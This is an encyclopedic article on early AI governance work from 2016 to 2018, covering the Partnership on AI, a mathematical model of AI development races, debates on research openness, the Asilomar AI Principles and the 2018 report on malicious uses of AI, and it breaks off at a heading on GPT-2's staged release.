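# Early AI governance work on coordination among AI developers, 2016–2018

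## AI developers and the fear of a race in 2016

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the study of the norms, policies and institutions under which people build and use AI. One of its central questions is whether companies and states competing to build very capable systems can agree to proceed carefully when each fears that a less careful rival will finish first. Four documents took up that question between 2016 and 2018. Researchers and executives meeting at Asilomar, California, drew up a list of principles in 2017. A report on malicious uses of AI followed in February 2018, and the laboratory OpenAI published its Charter in April. In August, Dafoe (2018), at Oxford, set out a research agenda for the field in *AI Governance*. During the same years, Paul Christiano and some other technical researchers tried to make safe AI so cheap to build that developers would have little left to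 agree about.

The concern in 2016 was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which nobody had yet built. OpenAI's Charter later defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden and colleagues (2023) define alignment slightly more broadly, in terms of the values of some person, institution or humanity as a whole, and consider the problem unsolved. In this literature, a race is a contest in which the advantage of leading is so large that competitors give up safety or other values to get ahead. The proposed remedy is coordination, in which developers or states adjust what they do because they expect others to do so too, whether through a norm, a pledge, an agreement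 or an institution.

### Who was trying to build AGI

When OpenAI launched, Fortune (2015) reported that much AI research took place inside Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, and at universities with close commercial ties. Most of it focused on particular tasks. But deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had produced surprising results since 2012. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had also brought worries about very capable machines to a wide audience, including Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

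The best-known laboratory pursuing general intelligence was DeepMind in London. It was founded in 2010, according to Tom's Hardware, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Its launch post (OpenAI 2015) described a non-profit with $1 billion in commitments from Musk, Sam Altman and other backers, which would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The post uses the term "human-level AI" but not the abbreviation AGI. An undated early "About" page, from when OpenAI had 60 staff, gives its mission as building safe AGI and spreading the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. The page also gives a reason for a safety-minded group to do frontier research, which is that a group at the front can influence the conditions under which AGI comes about.

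The field extended beyond two or three laboratories. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt at a full count and found 45 active AGI projects in 30 countries. Baum called this number a lower bound because he had only published information to work from, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found many projects that the first count had missed. Most of the 45 were small or medium-sized. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic project in Lausanne.

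Baum thought that there was a lot of potential for cooperation on safety. Most projects said their goal was either to benefit humanity or to advance knowledge, so their stated goals were compatible. Many shared staff or a parent organisation, or worked together. Almost all, including every one of the larger projects, were in the United States or an allied country, which Baum said could simplify policymaking. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The projects' stated goals may not be their real ones, and Baum himself remarks that most corporate projects did not list profit as a goal, though many presumably sought it. Most projects did nothing on AGI safety. Most also published their code, so anyone could build on it regardless of what the large laboratories agreed.

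OpenAI's founders privately thought about a race from the beginning. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and on OpenAI's own blog. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He thought a new project could attract many of the fifty or so best people, which suggests how small the field looked to insiders. By February 2016 Musk thought the chance of DeepMind succeeding would likely pass 10% within two or three years. A few days later he wrote of DeepMind: "If they win, it will be really bad news". In November 2015 Greg Brockman, who was to run OpenAI's engineering, had hoped for a neutral group that would collaborate widely and turn the conversation towards humanity winning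 rather than any one company. Litigation influenced which messages became public, so they may not be typical, but they do show both rivalry and a wish for cooperation among the same few people.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society (Partnership on AI) on 28 September 2016. OpenAI was not among the founders. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) welcomed the partnership on DeepMind's behalf as a way of "breaking down barriers between AI teams across leading companies". Conn (2016) reports in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* that Suleyman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were its first co-chairs.

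The Partnership's stated purpose was to do research and make recommendations. Fortune (2016) listed its topics as ethics and fairness, transparency and privacy, collaboration between people and AI systems, and the reliability and robustness of the technology. Each founder had a seat on a ten-member board, and the group did not intend to lobby governments. None of the listed topics concerned the pace of development, or what a company should do when a rival comes close to AGI. This was a mild form of coordination, in which companies discussed good practice while continuing to compete. It did give people who worried about AGI a way to take part in the discussions. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford that studied extreme risks, joined in order to work on safety-critical AI, and Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, a timeline of its first ten years, dates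 the start of a working group on that subject to 2018.

### The race model

The institute in Oxford also produced the most explicit argument for why such companies might cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, presents a small mathematical model of an AI race.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI, which the authors assume will be very powerful. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, and the losers' safety levels don't affect that risk.

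In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1 if a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they leave that case out.

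Suppose first that every team knows every other team's capability, and call the leader's margin over the second team *D*. The paper gives the result with hardly any derivation, but the reasoning is short. Let the leader choose safety *s*. The second team is behind by *D*, so it can win only by going below the leader's safety level by more than *D*, to just under *s* − *D*. If it does so, it wins and succeeds with a probability of about *s* − *D*, and that is also its expected payoff. If it holds back, the leader wins, the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and the second team gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking therefore pays when

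*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), that is, when *s* > *D*/*e*.

When the leader's safety is above *D*/*e*, the second team undercuts it. The leader can regain first place at a small further cost in safety, and does, and the second team answers. The cutting stops at *D*/*e*, where the second team no longer gains by going lower. The leader has no reason to go lower either, since each bit of safety it gives up reduces its own chance of success. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader ends up at

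*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*),

and the probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. (With *e* = 0 overtaking never pays, and the leader can be perfectly safe.) The resting point is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone.

With a lead of *D* = 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Once enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader takes full precautions and there is no disaster. The teams' skill and the danger of AI are the same in all three cases. Only how much the teams mind losing to each other changes, so Musk's remark about DeepMind is relevant to the risk of disaster as well as to his biography.

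The same payoffs explain why coordination is both attractive and fragile. Armstrong and colleagues note that friendlier teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium, but they do not work an example. The one here keeps *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5. In the race, the leader can expect 0.4 and the second team 0.2. If both promise full safety, the leader still wins, and they can expect 1 and 0.5, so each is two and a half times better off. Yet if the leader keeps the promise, the second team can drop its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect nearly 0.8 instead of 0.5. Both sides should want the agreement, but the one that is behind has a reason to break it. Verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping its word, is therefore part of the problem. At *e* = 1, the second team has no reason even to sign, because it gets nothing from the leader's success, safe or not.

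### More teams, more knowledge

To cover many possible races, the model draws each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum *µ* equally likely. When *µ* is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. When *µ* is near zero, skill hardly matters, and in the only equilibrium, no team takes any precautions.

Adding teams shrinks the typical lead, and a smaller lead means less safety. Under this assumption, the average gap between the best and second-best of *n* teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so with *µ* = 1 it is a third for two teams and a sixth for five.

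The authors also vary what the teams know. In one case no team knows any capability, even its own. There a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The price is extra risk in the one race in *n* that the team would have won anyway. The two balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again with a ceiling of 1. In another case each team knows its own capability only. Putting *µ* = 1 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

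| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every case in the table. Outside the table, extra teams reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and a little over 1% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is unlikely to come first in a large field.

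The authors were surprised to find that teams are never less safe knowing nothing about capabilities than knowing their own or everyone's. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, teams are safer when they know everything than when each knows only its own capability. At *e* = 1, the two cases are equally safe for *µ* up to 1, and above that private knowledge is safer.

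Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI research in 2013 resembled the case of complete ignorance, since organisations knew their own resources but had no idea how hard AI would be or which route led there. If they were right, the field was in the safest of the three situations and would leave it as teams learned more. The result also complicates agreements, because checking on a rival means learning about its capabilities. They noted in a footnote that secrecy, too, can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

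Their practical suggestions follow from the variables. Funders could favour technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Teams could lower enmity by building trust, sharing technology, pursuing joint projects or agreeing on common aims. The authors thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors would be to encourage teams to merge.

### What the results depend on

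The percentages above come from an algebraic argument that depends on a few assumptions, and they are not forecasts. The paper contains no data, and nobody has measured *e* for a real laboratory or *D* in units of safety.

The model's most important assumption is that the first AI settles everything. A losing team gets no second chance, no market share and no influence on what the winner does. If a system that came six months later were still worth having, teams would have less reason to gamble on being first. The model also assumes that each unit of precaution lowers a team's score by a full unit, and the race to the bottom depends on this tradeoff. If precautions barely lowered the score, a team would gain almost nothing by dropping them, which is equivalent to the high-*µ* case. Alignment researchers later called this tradeoff an alignment tax and tried to reduce it. Finally, the model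 assumes that a team can achieve total safety by giving up enough of its score, though in 2016 nobody knew how to align an AGI at any speed.

The model also assumes that all the teams know exactly how dangerous a given level of safety is, and agree about it. Real developers disagreed. In April 2016 a *New York Times* journalist sought Musk's reaction to remarks by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, including one that Musk's fears about AI were "hysterical". A team that thinks the danger is imaginary will skimp on safety even if it feels no enmity towards its rivals, and the formula does not account for this. The model leaves out governments, too, and assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other.

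These objections leave the direction of the effects intact. Competitors take more risk when the race is closer or they are more hostile to each other, provided that safety work takes time. Dafoe used the paper this way in 2018, citing it for the claim that misaligned AI is likely a much greater risk if laboratories and countries are racing, because safety work plausibly needs time and resources. This modest claim does not depend on the first AI settling everything or on anyone knowing the value of *e*.

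### Openness and the leader's margin

If a leading AI developer's safety depends on the size of its lead, then practices that shrink the lead deserve scrutiny, and in 2016 the obvious one was open research. The large companies routinely published papers and released code, and OpenAI had made openness part of its name. Musk defended the policy, arguing that the best protection against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group could hold the power alone. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) found safety researchers divided over openness, with many of them afraid of leaving AGI and its values to a few people.

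Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in *Global Policy* in 2017, gave the question its fullest treatment. He thought openness did good in the short run because it let more people use what already existed. He worried about the last stage before very advanced AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest, and more groups end up close to the front.

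A developer with only a small lead loses two options. The first is to pause. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that needs six months of work after the AI itself is finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would lose first place to a less careful competitor. The second option is to accept a handicap. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead can use it and keep the lead, even as a stopgap until better methods arrive. More competitors make both problems worse, because it becomes more likely that one team will go ahead without safeguards and harder for all of them to agree. On this view, the small number of developers in 2016 was an advantage that openness would remove.

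He thought openness about safety techniques was plainly good, as long as it did not give away too much else. Outsiders might be better than insiders at spotting dangers, since developers can fool themselves more easily about their system's safety than about its abilities. Openness about goals could build trust. He was torn about openness on capabilities because it would help societies prepare but, he wrote, citing the race model, might also make the race worse.

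Most of what a laboratory published in 2016 would have spread anyway by the time it mattered, so early openness did little harm, and a project could start open and close later. OpenAI's founders had much the same plan. According to emails that OpenAI released, Altman proposed in November 2015 requiring the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity, and in January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as AI drew nearer. Bostrom recognized, however, that if a laboratory can reverse its openness, rivals cannot read it as a commitment to share advanced AI.

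That commitment mattered because developers who expect to benefit from AI even if they lose the race have less motive to put speed before safety. In the race model, sharing research shrinks the lead (*D*), which raises the risk of disaster, while a credible promise to share the benefits lowers enmity (*e*), which reduces it. With enmity at 0.5, halving the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. Enmity would then also have to halve, to 0.25, to bring the chance back to 60%.

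Bostrom ends his paper with a list of measures that reduce enmity between developers without changing the leader's advantage. Developers could hold stock in one another, run joint research ventures, pledge to collaborate, or endorse the principle that advanced AI should serve only the common good. A neutral third party trusted by all might monitor progress and arbitrate disputes. Principles were endorsed at Asilomar in January 2017, and OpenAI's 2018 Charter included a pledge that would benefit a rival.

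## The Asilomar AI Principles, 2017

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on extreme risks from new technologies, organised the Asilomar conference. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded the institute in 2014. It holds invitation-only meetings of AI experts, and its short page about them, *Asilomar AI Principles*, lists "to improve coordination" as one of their purposes.

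The Future of Life Institute held its first conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. According to the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), that meeting led to two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons, which tens of thousands of people signed. The letter on beneficial AI called for more research on making AI robust and useful. Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* lists Musk, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and all three co-founders of DeepMind among the early signatories. People from rival organisations had therefore signed a common text before the Asilomar principles, though it was about research rather than competition.

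### Drafting by survey

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers started well before the second conference by reading existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiling a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and merging the ones that overlapped. They then surveyed the invitees, who suggested changes and additions, and revised the list heavily.

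At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They improved some principles, added several, and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed everyone present on each version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

This threshold makes the list good evidence of what the participants had in common. It also limited what the list could contain, because a little over a tenth of the participants could block any principle. A principle that placed a definite burden on the leading laboratories would have needed approval from almost everyone at a meeting to which those laboratories had sent people. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene, who took part, said in Conn (2017), *Joshua Greene Interview*, that the principles had to be general enough for agreement without being "completely empty".

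Participants argued even over general wording. The blogger Scott Alexander attended and described the debates in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes" and was amused to watch very clever people debate them over lunch. Some participants rolled their eyes at the project, while others became emotionally invested in it. The discussion at his own table was calm, but he heard that others nearly came to blows.

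More than 1,500 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). By June 2023 the total was 5,720, of whom 1,797 were AI or robotics researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google, Tom Gruber of Apple and Musk among the signatories, and also mentions research leaders at Facebook and OpenAI. Musk, who in 2016 had dreaded a DeepMind victory, endorsed the same text as DeepMind's head. But the institute describes these as endorsements by research leaders at the companies, whose signatures do not bind their employers.

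### The four principles on coordination

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups its 23 principles into research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Four of the principles relate to coordination.

Principle 5, headed "Race Avoidance", is the most direct: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." "Teams" could mean anything from a research group to a whole company or a government project, but it does not obviously include the investors and executives who set budgets and deadlines. "Actively cooperate" is fairly demanding, since a team that kept its own standards high but ignored its rivals would fall short. But the principle is narrower than its heading, because it does not require teams that keep to the safety standards to slow down or give up a lead.

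The principle also presupposes safety standards, which the other 22 do not supply. No such standards existed for AGI in 2017, so one team could sincerely consider its precautions adequate while a rival called them corner-cutting. Nobody has the job of settling such disagreements or checking what teams do, and teams face no penalty for a breach. There is also no guidance on whether a team that finds a rival cutting corners is still bound or may do the same. The race model predicts that safety will collapse in this situation.

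Principle 4 calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers. In *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, an article for the institute, Ariel Conn (2017) points out that this wording does not distinguish cooperation on safety from cooperation on development. A laboratory could therefore honour the principle by publishing its best algorithms. Bostrom, who spoke about openness at the conference according to the Future of Humanity Institute, had welcomed openness about safety techniques but was torn about openness on capabilities. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, whom Conn interviewed, praised industry laboratories for publishing openly and thought the practice was becoming a norm.

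Principle 18 reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It concerns armed forces, not the race to AGI, and does not specify who should act. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed the principles, told the Future of Life Institute that this arms race was already under way, using "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians. In the institute's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), the philosopher Susan Schneider doubted that the US government would support even major restrictions on such weapons, and noted that strategic programmes often depend on secrecy. The conference was not well placed to change this. Alexander writes that most participants were American or European and lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers.

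Under principle 23, developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and to benefit humanity as a whole, "rather than one state or organization". Bostrom had recommended nearly the same common-good principle to reduce enmity between developers. But the text gives no method for sharing the benefits, so a developer has little reason to believe that its rivals would follow the principle. In Conn (2017), *Patrick Lin Interview*, Lin, a philosopher of technology who also signed, called it perhaps the most ambitious of the principles and expected trouble over whose ethics would count as shared.

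### Whether companies could cooperate

In August 2017 the institute published *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), an article about principle 5. It opens with the problem that companies must compete to survive, and quotes Musk as saying that firms "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them.

Susan Craw, a computing professor, thought cooperation would be hard among teams racing to a product, and she saw no way to police it except through people accepting the principle. Schneider expected trouble from countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy. Lin thought a cooperative culture had to come first, and that the AI field was badly placed to develop one. He said in his interview that architects, doctors and lawyers have required training, licences and professional codes, whereas anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer.

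Greene called cutting corners "an act of selfishness" because, he argued, the only reason to race at the expense of safety is the belief that the benefits will go disproportionately to oneself. But a team may also race because it thinks a rival's victory would be bad for everyone, as the OpenAI emails show. Such a team does not consider itself selfish, and an appeal to the public good may even make it go faster.

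John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, was the most hopeful of the five. He argued that a company that takes time over safety standards learns how its product affects people, makes a better product and earns trust. If he was right, principle 5 would need little enforcement. But his argument works best for faults that customers can notice, and less well for a rare catastrophe, which might give no warning before the race was over.

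None of these five worked at a leading AI laboratory, so Musk's remark is the article's only testimony from the "teams" themselves. Conn ends with questions that the principle leaves unanswered: how teams could monitor their work without revealing trade secrets, and how to include companies outside the West, especially in China, when the Partnership on AI consisted mainly of Western organisations.

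### What a shared statement can do

One argument for such a statement is that it can create common knowledge among rivals. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Alexander retells a story from one of the talks, about a postdoctoral researcher who hid his interest in AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly working on it too. Both would have spoken earlier had they known. Similarly, the head of a laboratory may skimp on safety because he thinks his rivals don't care about it. A public statement with their names on it gives him some reason to think otherwise.

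This is not a strong reason, because signers gave up nothing and someone without that worry could also sign. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed although principle 19, on not assuming upper limits to AI capabilities, bothered him. He thought talk of superhuman AI distracted from job losses and terrorism. Alexander himself remarks that the conference created common knowledge of agreement on the value of alignment research "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". That may still be useful, because researchers who believe their colleagues take safety seriously can raise it at work without embarrassment, and the belief may become true.

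Greene argues for agreeing on the principles early. He borrows the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, who held that a fair arrangement is one people would choose without knowing who they were going to be. In 2017 nobody knew which company or country would build very powerful AI first, so most people could comfortably agree that it should serve everyone. Greene wanted that expectation in place before anyone had "a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it". This is a good argument for acting early, but the signatories were not all equally ignorant of their prospects, since Hassabis and Musk had much better reason than a philosophy professor to think that their own organisation might build it first.

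Avin suggested that researchers might be able to enforce a norm without a regulator. AI skills were so scarce that researchers could make demands of their employers about openness and choice of projects as well as salary, and those who cared about safety could hold their companies to good practice. On this view, researchers' personal signatures matter more than a company pledge would. But researchers would need to be able to tell what counts as a violation, and principle 5 gives them little guidance.

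Finally, people who did not attend the conference can use a published text. The institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest models cited the principles, though it quoted principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with commensurate care, and not the one on racing.

### Objections to the principles

Early critics found the principles too agreeable. *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI* (Stilgoe and Maynard, 2017) called them "good stuff" but "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie". Supporters had similar reservations. Havens liked principle 4 but wanted the next sentence to be "Give me a next step to make that happen." Lin thought norms were much better than nothing and could postpone a disaster, but that people were "in for a rough ride" if norms were the main defence.

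Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, objected that the two principles on transparency were much too narrow because they cover only the causes of harm and decisions in court. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and means of advanced systems. This would also have helped with principle 5, because rivals and regulators cannot notice corner-cutting in a project they know nothing about.

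The most developed critique is Blue and Hogan (2024), *Getting democracy wrong*, which compares the AI meeting with its famous predecessor. In 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. The scientists had already agreed to a voluntary moratorium on the research. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations on containment into guidelines for funding such work. No public funder did the same for the AI principles, and the companies that mattered most paid for their own research. Paul Berg, who organised the biology meetings, later warned that the approach would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

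Blue and Hogan also object that invited experts and wealthy backers drafted the principles without the public or leading critics of AI, and that the result shifts attention from present harms to speculative future ones. The first objection is hard to answer. The second is overstated as a description of the text, because only five of the 23 principles fall under longer-term issues and several concern privacy, liberty and the use of AI in courts.

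### California's resolutions

The principles' clearest official use was in California. The California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018), which the Assembly passed in June and the Senate on 30 August, expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. It imposed no duties on developers, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledged when it celebrated the vote that the principles were not enforceable. Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who led the effort, said the endorsement would help reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI. This is an odd argument for principles that include race avoidance, and it suggests that legislators thought race avoidance would require little sacrifice.

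Five years later another assemblyman introduced the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), which the committee analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), called "virtually identical". No organisation registered support or opposition. The Assembly adopted it 74 to 0, but the Senate sent it to a committee, where it lapsed. The legislature still endorsed other AI principles that same month, when it adopted the California Legislature's *SCR 17* (2023) in support of the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights".

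### Evidence on voluntary commitments

The best evidence on whether companies behave differently after endorsing such statements concerns a later and more specific set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how fully they had carried out these commitments. The average score for public reporting was 64%, with Apple at 14% and Anthropic at 100%. Only five of the 16 received credit for reporting safety evaluations, the part of that commitment closest to principle 5.

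These scores show uneven compliance, but not how much of it the promises caused. The companies with high scores tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and may have been more inclined to do these things anyway. Still, scoring was possible because the White House commitments contained actions that an outsider can look for, such as publishing an evaluation. The study recommends that future commitments have clear definitions, fit each company's role and come with public verification. Principle 5 has none of these features, so no one could later establish whether a company that endorsed it in 2017 had kept its word.

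## The report on malicious uses of AI, 2018

In February 2017, a month after the Asilomar conference, Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford on "bad actor risks" in AI. More than thirty people attended, including specialists in computer security, drones and counterterrorism; staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft; and Stuart Armstrong, who had helped write the race model. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the results a year later in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

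Of the 26 authors, seven worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, including Allan Dafoe, and four at the Cambridge centre. Three worked at OpenAI, the only leading AI laboratory with staff among the authors. The rest came from other universities, the security company Endgame, the Center for a New American Security (a think tank), the funder Open Philanthropy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online. The authors wrote that they still disagreed on many points.

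The report covers deliberate misuse, in which a criminal, a terrorist or a government uses AI to harm others' security. It excludes the "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, for which it cites Armstrong's paper, although it calls such threats real, important and urgent. It also considers only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years. The coordination it recommends therefore concerns what researchers publish and share, and has little to do with the pace of AGI development. A laboratory could take every precaution with its own systems and still contribute to the problem by publishing research that someone else misuses.

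### How AI changes attacks

Brundage and colleagues divide the threats into digital, physical and political security. Their main digital example is spear phishing, in which an attacker poses as a friend or colleague to extract passwords or money. It works better than ordinary phishing, but someone skilled has to research each victim and write a plausible message, which limits how many people an attacker can target this way. If software can do the research and the writing, attackers can target many more people, including those who were previously not worth the effort.

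The physical threats include swarms of drones that no human team could steer by hand. In one invented scenario, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same make as a ministry's. The robot joins the ministry's own machines, cleans floors until it recognises the finance minister's face, and approaches her. Political threats include surveillance, targeted propaganda and forged video. "Deepfakes", which put one person's face on another's body, became popular while the report was being written.

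AI also spreads easily. Powerful computers are expensive, but researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks, and papers often came with their code. If that continued for five years, the authors expected attackers to become considerably more dangerous. They were more hopeful about defence where they could see a solution that needed little new coordination and suited the interests of those who would bear the burden. Restricting publication meets the last two conditions poorly, since it needs a lot of coordination and researchers lose credit for work they withhold.

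### The recommendations

The report makes four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm, and let this influence what they work on and whom they warn. The field should borrow good practices from disciplines with more experience of this problem, such as computer security. More groups should join the discussion, including civil society, national security experts and the general public.

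These requests are modest, and none would require a laboratory to withhold anything. The authors explain that they mainly wanted to draw attention to possible measures, because detailed proposals might be unworkable. The more demanding ideas appear among their four priority areas for research.

One area is learning from computer security, for instance through "red teaming", in which experts attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Another is a culture of responsibility, which covers ethics teaching, whistleblower protection and statements of principle. The authors cite the Asilomar principles as an example and ask what would keep such statements from becoming "greenwash". The third area covers technical and legal measures, including whether anyone could monitor the world's computing hardware as inspectors monitor nuclear material. The fourth is openness, where the authors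 ask whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results.

### Four ways to share less

Whereas Bostrom had worried that openness would shrink a leading developer's margin over its rivals, Brundage and colleagues worry that it helps attackers. They treat openness as a matter of degree, from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of the program), to source code with a trained model and tutorials. The less a laboratory shares, the more skill and computing power attackers and honest researchers alike need to reproduce the result.

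In a risk assessment before publication, researchers would ask what could happen if everyone had their result, and then decide how much to publish. Security researchers often do this already, showing that an attack is possible without publishing a working version. For AI, the report gives the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which would be useful to fraudsters. It also describes a possible institution that would hold back a paper until safeguards exist but record who made the discovery first, so that the researchers keep the credit.

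A single laboratory achieves little by withholding a risky result, because a less cautious one can still publish it. If ten laboratories can produce the same result and each has an independent 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all ten withhold it is about 35%. If only one of them assesses risks, it loses the credit to a rival and attackers still get the method.

Under central access licensing, customers send requests to a system on the provider's computers and never receive the system itself. The provider can forbid harmful uses in its terms, limit how fast customers make requests, and charge enough to make mass phishing unprofitable. Companies already sold image recognition this way. But an attacker may be able to reconstruct a model from its outputs, and the arrangement concentrates power in the providers. Some workshop participants considered concentration of power the biggest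 threat from AI.

The provider's limits constrain only people who need that provider. If a competitor offers an equally good model for download, or runs a service with laxer rules, abusers will use that instead. The report therefore asks whether the technological gap is large enough to stop those without access from building the same thing.

**Sharing among trusted organisations.** Under this proposal, laboratories would share a hazardous capability, such as automated hacking, only with organisations that meet agreed standards of security and ethics. Members of the group might accept random inspections by one another or by a third party. Companies already exchange information about cyberattacks through similar groups. Members would publish their work if they concluded that wider release was harmless.

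This arrangement needs more than one participant, and the participants must trust each other. A leak by one member defeats the others' precautions, as does an outsider with the same capability. If the members are competitors, the leader may also lose some of its lead by sharing a powerful tool with a rival. The inspections resemble the verification that a safety agreement between racing developers would need, so experience with one might help with the other.

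Under responsible disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair (a patch), and then publishes. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" asks whether this practice should extend to flaws specific to AI, such as vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a system misclassifies them. It leaves open whom the finder should notify, how long the finder should wait, and what would count as a patch for a trained model.

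Unlike the other three measures, privately warning a maker about a flaw helps the maker even if no one else does it. But waiting to publish the flaw protects users only if everyone who finds it waits, and finders have little reason to wait if makers ignore their warnings.

The authors thought that limiting the spread of code would not fully succeed on its own, because compliance would be imperfect and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. It might still hold back less capable attackers. They also warned laboratories not to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that served their commercial interests, and asked anyone who withheld work to explain why in public. In an appendix, they asked how a research community could adopt such practices without regulation, which OpenAI tried to do a year later.

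### The staged release of GPT-2

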